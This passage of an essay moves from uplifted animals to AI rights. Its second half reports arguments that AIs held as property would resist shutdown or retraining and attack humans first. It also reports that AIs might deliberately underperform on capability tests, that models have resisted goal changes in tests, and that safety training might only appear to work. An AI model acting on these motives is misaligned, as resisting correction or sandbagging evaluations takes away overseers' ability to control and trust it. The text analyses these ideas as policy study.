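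He also predicts that uplifted apes would fit in with neither humans nor other apes, and would resent the experiment that made them. Humans have not yet given full rights to all other humans, so he expects the apes to become curiosities or slaves to science. This is a guess, but current law supports it. Animals are property nearly everywhere, and the owner of a female animal usually owns her young. Virginia's act of 1662 applied much the same rule to enslaved women's children. Unless legislators changed the rule first, an uplifted chimpanzee would be born the property of whoever owned its mother.

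Uplift would be expensive, and a company that paid for it would probably expect a return in labour, which would make the change harder. Dvorsky agrees that uplift without legal protection would lead to abuse, so he wants governments to recognise some animals as persons first. He was encouraged by New Zealand's decision in 1999 to require official approval for any research on great apes, and by a 2006 Spanish proposal to give apes some of the protections of persons. Courts have often been more cautious. In 2022 New York's highest court ruled five to two that an elephant called Happy was not a person with a right to seek release from the Bronx Zoo.

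### Breeding peaceful neighbours

The economist Miles Kimball also fears war but still favours uplift. In *The Moral Duty of Uplift (in David Brin's Sense)* (2020), he suggests uplifting bonobos, chimpanzees, gorillas, dolphins and octopuses until they can write novels, while otherwise changing them as little as safety allows. He expects the technology to exist within a century. He thinks people who can love those unlike themselves are better, and also stronger because they can form broad alliances against those who love only their own kind. He concedes that humans may not be ready, since they still struggle to love other humans.

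To prevent war, Kimball would "domesticate" the new species, making its members nonviolent at least towards humans, as breeders did in turning wolves into dogs. Something like this is probably feasible. In 1959, Soviet geneticists began breeding the tamest foxes from a fur farm, and within a few decades they had foxes that sought out human company. But even after thousands of years of domestication, dogs still bite millions of people a year, and a chimpanzee or an octopus is a less promising starting point than a wolf.

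The proposal might also leave the second species defenseless. Fukuyama warns that human faults and virtues are connected, and that people without aggression could not defend themselves. A species that could never hurt humans would have little to bargain with when humans took its land or wages. It could refuse to work, but it could not resist if humans used force to break the strike. Because Kimball would remove violence from only one side, his remedy would make a war between equals less likely but increase the risk that the second species would become a servant caste.

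A milder proposal, which is easier to defend, would give uplifted chimpanzees calmer tempers but leave them able to fight in self-defence. Wild chimpanzees kill members of neighbouring communities, so calmer tempers would make uplifted chimpanzees safer for each other as well as for humans. Peaceful species could still come into conflict over fishing rights, jobs or votes.

### Common citizenship or separate lives

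Hughes (2004) argues in *Humanism for personhood* that anyone who can think, feel and be aware of existing over time is a person, and that every person should be a citizen, whether ape, human, posthuman or machine. Annas and colleagues believe that human rights depend on belonging to the human species. Hughes calls this "human-racism" and compares it to the belief that only white men were fit to be citizens.

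Hughes's rule would remove an official reason to treat an uplifted dolphin as an outsider, but he says that foetuses and brain-dead people are not persons. A strict test of self-awareness might also exclude newborn babies and people with severe dementia, which is the kind of loss Fukuyama fears. Governments could avoid this by protecting every human as well as every non-human person, though Hughes would object to making species count at all.

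Differences in how species reproduce would also complicate common citizenship. A female common octopus can lay more than 100,000 eggs. If even one in a thousand survived to voting age, each mother would add a hundred voters, and octopus voters would soon outnumber human voters. Humans would then want to limit octopus births or octopus votes, and either limit would make octopuses second-class citizens. Greek and Turkish Cypriots failed to agree on fair shares of power even though neither group was growing nearly that fast.

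Separation would avoid the quarrel over votes. Miller (2013), in *Rights of self-delimiting peoples*, discusses human groups who want no part of the wider society and generally avoid all contact with it. These groups have largely not benefited from the growth of indigenous rights. They have no say in the institutions that grant those rights. To qualify for full protection, a people usually has to prove things such as a history of contact or visible use of its land, and a people that has avoided everyone may have no such proof.

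The Sentinelese, who live on a small island in the Bay of Bengal, have little conflict with outsiders because the two sides hardly meet. They attack most visitors, and in 2018 they killed an American missionary. India has not retaliated, and forbids anyone to come within about nine kilometres of the island. This separation depends entirely on India, because the Sentinelese could not stop an army. They might fare worse if someone found oil under the island.

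Uplifted animals might want a similar reserve, and Raven would like to give ordinary animals something close to one by restoring their habitats and then leaving them alone. In a posthuman society, the people living apart might be ordinary humans who refused enhancement. They would have no distinct language or ancestral territory to justify their separation, and their children might want to leave. They would also rely on the restraint of more powerful beings, so the weakness in Bostrom's reply about law would affect them too.

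Hughes's citizenship and Miller's separation can overlap, because citizens can choose to live apart. The Amish, a Christian community in the United States, refuse much modern technology and keep largely to themselves. Wisconsin fined Amish parents for taking their children out of school after the eighth grade, but the Supreme Court ruled in 1972 that the state had to let them. The Amish could live apart from other Americans partly because they had the same right to go to court.

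## Does the same reasoning apply to artificial intelligence?

The Amish could defend their way of life in court because the law counted them as persons. An AI system has no such standing. It is property, and its owner may copy, change or delete it at will. In *AI Rights for Human Safety*, Salib and Goldstein (2026) argue that treating AIs as property pushes humans and capable AIs towards war, and that giving AIs a few ordinary commercial rights could make war less likely. Salib is a law professor, and Goldstein is the philosopher who applied the bargaining model of war to artificial agents.

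Like Goldstein's account of the causes of war, their argument concerns AIs with moderate power, roughly equal to humanity's. Humans can control weaker systems without giving them rights.

### Why each side would attack

A company that owns an AI wants all of its work. If the AI's goals overlap with the company's by only 40 per cent, a replacement with 80 per cent overlap is worth much more to the company, so it will want to switch the first AI off or retrain it. Courts and police would support the company. An AI that cares about its own goals therefore has a reason to resist and to disable everyone who might help its owner. The rest of humanity shares this danger, although the company gets the benefit of the shutdown.

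Salib and Goldstein model this as a game in which each side chooses once whether to attack the other or leave it alone. For humans, attacking means shutting AIs down, retraining them or controlling them completely. For AIs, it means doing whatever would permanently stop humans from pursuing their goals.

| | Humans attack | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
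| AIs leave humans alone | AIs 0, humans 5,000 | 3,000 each |

If humans attack, AIs get 1,000 by attacking too and nothing by holding back. If humans hold back, AIs get 5,000 by attacking and 3,000 by holding back too. Attacking is better for AIs either way, and the same is true for humans. Both sides therefore attack and get 1,000 each, although they would have gotten 3,000 each if both had held back. Game theorists call this a *prisoner's dilemma*. Legal penalties would not deter the AIs, because they already expect humans to destroy them.

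The numbers are invented and only their order matters, but that order is also an assumption. If a surprise attack were worth less than peace, the game would be a stag hunt, in which each side attacks only if it expects the other to. Salib and Goldstein accept that other games are possible and say they chose the prisoner's dilemma partly because it is the hardest to escape.

### A right not to be harmed

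The obvious remedy, forbidding owners to delete an AI or change its goals without its consent, would still let them make the AI work for them all the time. Humans would then choose between exploiting AIs within the law and leaving them alone.

| | Humans exploit AIs | Humans leave AIs alone |
|---|---|---|
| AIs attack | 1,000 each | AIs 5,000, humans 0 |
| AIs obey | AIs 1,500, humans 3,500 | 3,000 each |

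With these numbers, the right prevents war, because exploited AIs get 1,500 by obeying and only 1,000 by rebelling, and humans prefer 3,500 to 3,000. But the arrangement is fragile. Obedient AIs must get more than 1,000 and humans must keep more than 3,000, so there must be more than 4,000 to divide. Salib and Goldstein show that if the gain from a one-sided attack were 3,999 instead of 5,000, no right of this kind could prevent war.

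The promise would also be hard to believe. Anything AIs gain from the right is something humans could otherwise have taken from them, so humans would always be tempted to cancel it, especially if they expected AIs to grow stronger. It would also be dangerous for humans to leave AIs alone instead of exploiting them, because the AIs could then get a payoff of 5,000 by attacking and only 3,000 by keeping the peace.

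### Trade

Salib and Goldstein propose *private-law rights* instead, meaning the rights to make contracts, hold property and sue for harm. Corporations, which are not human either, already have these rights. An AI might use them to trade a vaccine design for computing time. Without an enforceable contract, the other party would do best to take the design and withhold the computing time, and the AI would know this and refuse to trade. If a court would enforce the contract, the trade could go ahead.

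Humans and AIs could not rely on a contract not to attack each other, because after a successful attack there would be no court left to enforce it. Courts can enforce small bargains, however, and the gains from them add up. Salib and Goldstein suppose that each trade is worth 3 to each side and that a surprise attack is worth 5,000 to the attacker. After 1,667 trades, each side has gained 5,001, more than it could get from attacking.

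They leave out that later gains are usually worth less than immediate ones, and say that including this would generally only increase the number of trades needed. That holds only if value declines very slowly. If each trade were worth 0.1 per cent less than the one before, even an endless series would be worth only 3,000, and attacking would still be the better choice. For trading to be better, the decline would have to be below 0.06 per cent per trade. Billions of trades a year could meet this condition, but occasional trades could do so only if each was worth much more.

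Trade also doesn't remove the danger completely, because the new game is a stag hunt, in which peace is each side's best choice only if it expects the other side to be peaceful too. Salib and Goldstein would therefore grant the rights early, while AIs are still too weak to threaten anyone. Humans would be giving up labour they could have taken without paying, which would make their good intentions easier to believe.

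There is some evidence that trade has this effect among humans. Salib and Goldstein cite a study by Saumitra Jha, who found less religious violence in Indian cities where Hindus and Muslims had long traded with each other. In an experiment by Jha and Moses Shayo, Israelis who had the chance to trade Israeli and Palestinian shares became more likely to vote for parties that favoured peace. But none of these people had a trading partner that might soon be able to do everything without them.

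### If AIs came to own nearly everything

AIs do not die or divide their estates among heirs, and they may be able to earn and save much faster than people. Suppose they begin with 1 per cent of all wealth, and their holdings grow by 30 per cent a year while human holdings grow by 2 per cent. After 38 years, AIs would own 99 per cent of all wealth, but humans would still be about twice as rich as at the start.

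Some supporters of AI rights think this would be acceptable. *The moral argument for giving AIs autonomy*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes "peaceful human disempowerment", in which humans lose much of their share of wealth, status and decision-making, but nobody uses violence. If AIs heated the atmosphere until humans could not survive, that would not count as peaceful.

Humans would then depend on rich AIs to respect what little property humans still owned. *The case for AI property rights* argues that they would, because AIs living under the same property law as humans would have reason not to undermine it. If AIs took property from humans, each AI would have to worry that its own might be taken next.

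This argument is weaker when there is an obvious place for the taking to stop, and the line between humans and AIs would be a very obvious one. Virginia's planters strictly enforced property law among themselves while owning people, and few of them worried that slavery would spread to white landowners. A difference in kind might therefore make it safer for AIs to rob humans, because AIs would not fear being next.

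### If human work lost its value

Peace through trade also requires humans to have something to sell. AIs might buy land or minerals from humans, but only until they had all they wanted. After that, humans could offer only their work.

Salib and Goldstein argue that human work could keep its value even if AIs were better at everything, because of *comparative advantage*. A tax lawyer who charges $1,000 an hour could do her own tax return in half an hour, but she would lose $500 of paid work. She is better off paying an accountant $300, even if he is slower. Similarly, an AI that wanted to find as many prime numbers as possible, and was short of computer chips, might hire humans to maintain its servers. It would save its chips for finding primes and give the humans vaccine designs in return.

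The argument depends on which resource the AI is short of. Humans can live without advanced chips, but they need energy and land. If the AI were short of energy, feeding human workers would use up the resource it needed most, and Salib and Goldstein accept that it would then do better to seize the power supply and let humans starve.

*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) suggests that an AI strong enough to take everything humans produce might take only part of it, because people who lose everything have no reason to keep producing. Humans would probably avoid catastrophe but be worse off. Their position would be much like that of the Copts under Egypt's poll tax, except that humans would have no equivalent of converting to Islam to escape the tax.

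Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, works out when trade would leave humans at least as well off as they were before AI. Suppose new technology makes resources five times as productive when humans use them, so humans need only a fifth of all resources to live as well as before. An AI that cares nothing for humans will give up at most the fraction of its output that it would lose without them.

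- If the AI could produce 70 per cent of its output alone, it would be willing to give humans up to 30 per cent of the resources, and both sides could gain.
- If it could produce 90 per cent alone, it would give them at most 10 per cent. Humans would be worse off than before AI, although there had been no war.
- If it could produce everything alone, it would leave humans the fifth they need only if they could otherwise destroy more than a fifth of what it could produce.

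Even when a good bargain is possible, humans may not get it, because an AI with enough bargaining power will pay them only what it must. Mohseni adds that bargaining power belongs to particular people and companies rather than to humans as a group. If many people offer the same work, they undercut each other until a deal with the AI leaves them no better off than having no deal. A company that controlled the only supply of an essential chip could do very well while most people did badly.

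Mohseni assumes without proof that AIs will need humans less as they become more capable. Salib and Goldstein agree that private-law rights will do little good once human work is worth nothing to AIs, so they disagree with Mohseni mainly about how long that will take. They also judge the outcome differently. Salib and Goldstein want to prevent war, but in Mohseni's account humans can lose nearly everything without a war, much like a species whose competitor eats its food.

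### If rights made AIs too strong

An AI with money could buy computing power, weapons or political influence. Salib and Goldstein concede that rights could make humans less safe in this way, but only if three conditions hold:

1. The AI has moderate power when it gets the rights.
2. It can use them to become significantly more powerful.
3. It becomes so powerful that it would lose almost nothing by attacking humans and gain nothing by trading with them.

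Humans might have won a war against the original AI, but they would have no hope against the later one.

To prevent this, Salib and Goldstein would attach duties to the rights. AIs would not be allowed to improve themselves without human oversight or to invest in weapons or political influence, and they would have to disclose how they used their computing power. Courts would base penalties on how much a violation helped an AI gain overwhelming power, even if it had done no harm yet. Humans could also prepare to destroy the production of advanced chips if they were losing a war, which would hurt AIs far more than people.

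Salib and Goldstein think AI rights are much more likely to reduce the danger than to increase it, but they reach this conclusion by assuming that war is practically certain without rights. If the chance of war were only 20 per cent and humans would lose half of such wars, their risk of defeat would be 10 per cent. Rights would then make humans safer only if the risk of creating an overwhelming AI was below 10 per cent, ignoring the damage from wars that humans won.

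### Votes, territory and a limit on growth

Goldstein suggests two political remedies, both based on the finding that democracies almost never fight each other. One is to make AIs citizens of existing democracies, so that they identify with those countries rather than with other AIs. Humans could also build AIs with many different designs, which would make it harder for them to act together.

The other is to give AIs a democratic state with a defined territory, such as Antarctica. Its border would be a focal point, and each side would have something to lose. Goldstein also mentions the physicist Leo Szilard's 1955 proposal that nuclear powers publish "price lists" of what they would destroy in return for each attack. Humans and AIs could use a similar list that matches each human city with a computing centre.

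Citizenship would scatter AIs among human countries and give them human allies. A separate state would instead give them the government, treasury and perhaps army they would need to fight humans as a bloc, though it would also give humans a government to sign a treaty with. Even between human groups, there is little evidence that a new border brings peace by itself, and a border around an Antarctic state would separate AIs from humans less effectively because AIs could keep copies of themselves in other countries.

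Copying also makes citizenship for AIs a problem. If each copy had a vote, an AI that copied itself a million times before an election could outvote a city. Salib and Goldstein leave open whether AIs should vote, noting that foreign companies and immigrants can often enforce contracts without being able to vote. But they would not let AIs copy themselves without oversight.

To prevent sudden power shifts, Goldstein would also limit how fast AIs become more capable and stop them from improving other AIs.

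In November 2026 Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT, proposed a related limit. According to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (November 2026), AI companies would agree on how far AI may exceed human ability, and could raise the limit only after showing that they had adequate safeguards. Goldstein's cap on the speed of change would still allow a gap of any size to develop slowly, while OpenAI's cap on the size of the gap would still allow it to open suddenly. OpenAI wants humans to stay in control, while Goldstein wants the two sides to be able to trust a deal.

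Either limit requires a reliable way to measure ability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, suggested measuring how well a model predicts text. Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, a rival company, objected in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (December 2026) that this measure misses much of what makes a model capable and is easy to game. Mohseni points out that the AIs themselves might game it. If humans stop every AI they find to be highly capable, even a harmless AI has a reason to do badly on the test.

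### The case for no rights

Others think that AIs should have no rights and should remain under human control. Pope Leo XIV told a group of AI scientists in October 2026 that giving AI systems rights or legal personhood could obscure human responsibility. He also wanted humans to oversee all decisions about life, freedom and the use of force, according to *Pope offers scientists 5 considerations in guiding AI's development* (Catholic World News, October 2026). His worry about responsibility is practical as well as moral, because a company could put a risky business in the name of an AI with no money, leaving victims unable to collect damages.

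Microsoft's draft code of conduct for its own models, published in September 2026, puts human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task. According to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (September 2026), a model must accept being shut down, and must fail at a task rather than get around the rules to finish it. Microsoft had not yet used the draft in training.

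If such training works, there is no prisoner's dilemma, because an AI that accepts being switched off has no reason to attack first. Salib and Goldstein consider what happens if it fails, and cite tests in which existing models resisted attempts to change their goals. The worst case would be training that only appeared to work, since humans would keep treating AIs as property while the AIs had strong reason to resist.

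*Precautionary Governance of Autonomous AI* (2026) objects to ownership for a different reason. It argues that owning something that acts for itself is a category mistake, which Roman and American slave law also made. But slaves had lives of their own that slavery damaged, and nobody knows whether AIs have anything comparable.

Giving AIs rights may be compatible with controlling them, though some experts fear it would make switching off a dangerous AI illegal. *AI Rights with an Off-Switch* (2026) argues that the law already balances rights against safety. Governments can imprison people after a fair hearing, and could shut down an AI after one too. However, a dangerous AI might do its damage before the hearing began.

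### Do people treat machines as an out-group?

Goldstein expects humans to see AIs as an out-group and thinks politicians might blame them for lost jobs. The evidence so far is mixed.

In six studies with 3,312 participants, Jackson, Castelo and Gray (2020) found that thinking about robot workers made people less prejudiced against other humans. Participants became more willing to accept people of another race or religion as leaders or relatives. In a simulated economy, they also paid workers of different groups more equally. The researchers think this happened because robots made all humans seem like one group. That group might also unite against the robots, but these studies did not test this.

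Other experiments suggest that being on the same team can matter more than being human. Marlena Fraune and colleagues (2017) had people play a game in mixed teams of humans and robots and choose how loud a noise to inflict on each player. The participants were kinder to robots on their own team than to humans on the other team. This resembles the earlier finding that people pay less attention to race when it does not predict who is on whose side.

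People may also cheat machines more readily than they cheat each other. Jurgis Karpus and colleagues (2021) had people play games for money with humans and with AIs. The players expected AIs to cooperate about as much as humans would, but were more willing to take advantage of a cooperative AI than a cooperative human. In a later study, Karpus's team found this difference among American but not Japanese players, so it is probably not a fixed human reaction to machines. People's willingness to exploit AIs matters for Salib and Goldstein's proposal because AIs would have to trust human courts and juries to enforce contracts against human defendants.

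How people react also depends on what they think an AI is like. *Mental Models of Autonomy and Sentience Shape Reactions to AI* (2025) reports experiments with descriptions of AIs that could act independently, feel, do both or do neither. People found an AI more threatening if it could act independently, and were more concerned about how others treated it if it could feel. In a representative survey of American adults in 2023, Jacy Reese Anthis and colleagues found that 38 per cent supported legal rights for AIs that could feel, but 69 per cent supported a ban on creating them.

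AIs may have group loyalties too. *When Agents See Humans as the Outgroup* (Wang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) repeated the minimal-group experiment with 64 AI agents built on language models. Like the people in earlier experiments, the agents favoured their own group. The bias disappeared when the researchers told the agents that the other group was human, but it could return when the agents were unsure whether they were dealing with humans.

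Wang and colleagues think the models learned the bias from human writing and learned a separate rule about treating humans fairly elsewhere in their training. If so, the models copied the prejudice from humans rather than developing it because they are machines. But people who deal with AIs in writing cannot easily prove they are human, so the models could fail to apply the rule to them when they need it.

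### Copies, design and mixed loyalties

AIs don't fit the idea of a species well, partly because they are hard to count. *How to Count AIs* (2026) describes a case where it is unclear whether a set of AI agents is one actor or 18 actors with separate tasks and memories. A court would need to know this before deciding which one had broken a contract. Salib and Goldstein treat copies as a single decision-maker if they share the same goals and can coordinate, so a million copies might count as one party to a treaty. But copies that worked for different owners and had different memories might soon disagree.

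*Against Coercion* (2026) proposes that AIs should own their program files and the computers they need to exist, but it also leaves open how to count agents that can multiply. It argues that AIs would want legal protection from each other as well as from humans. An AI that feared a rival AI would delete it might prefer a human court to none.

Companies also design AIs, and can try to give them goals that suit humans more directly than any parent can choose a child's values. But companies choose what sells, and AIs that keep more resources for themselves may spread faster than generous ones. Mohseni calculates how heavy the penalties must be to prevent this. If generous AIs leave a tenth of their resources to humans, and inspectors catch half of the selfish ones, the penalty must be more than a fifth of a selfish AI's resources. If the inspectors are themselves AIs, selfishness could spread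 among them too, and they would then catch fewer selfish AIs.

The most important difference between AIs and a second species may be that AIs' interests need not divide along the line between humans and machines. An AI that wants to find prime numbers has no more in common with one that wants to run a shipping company than with a human mathematician. An AI that does exactly what its owner wants sides with its owner against the owner's rivals, human or not. In that case, Mohseni notes, everyone else is bargaining with the people who control the AIs and has to hope that those people care about them.

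Humans may also fight each other over AIs. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (2025) predicts that people who grow attached to humanlike AIs will want to protect them, which would put them in conflict with people who see the AIs only as products. It recommends that designers and governments try to reduce such conflicts, whether or not the AIs feel anything. For example, a company that made its chatbot seem vulnerable would gain loyal customers, and some of them might later vote to give the chatbot rights that their neighbours oppose.
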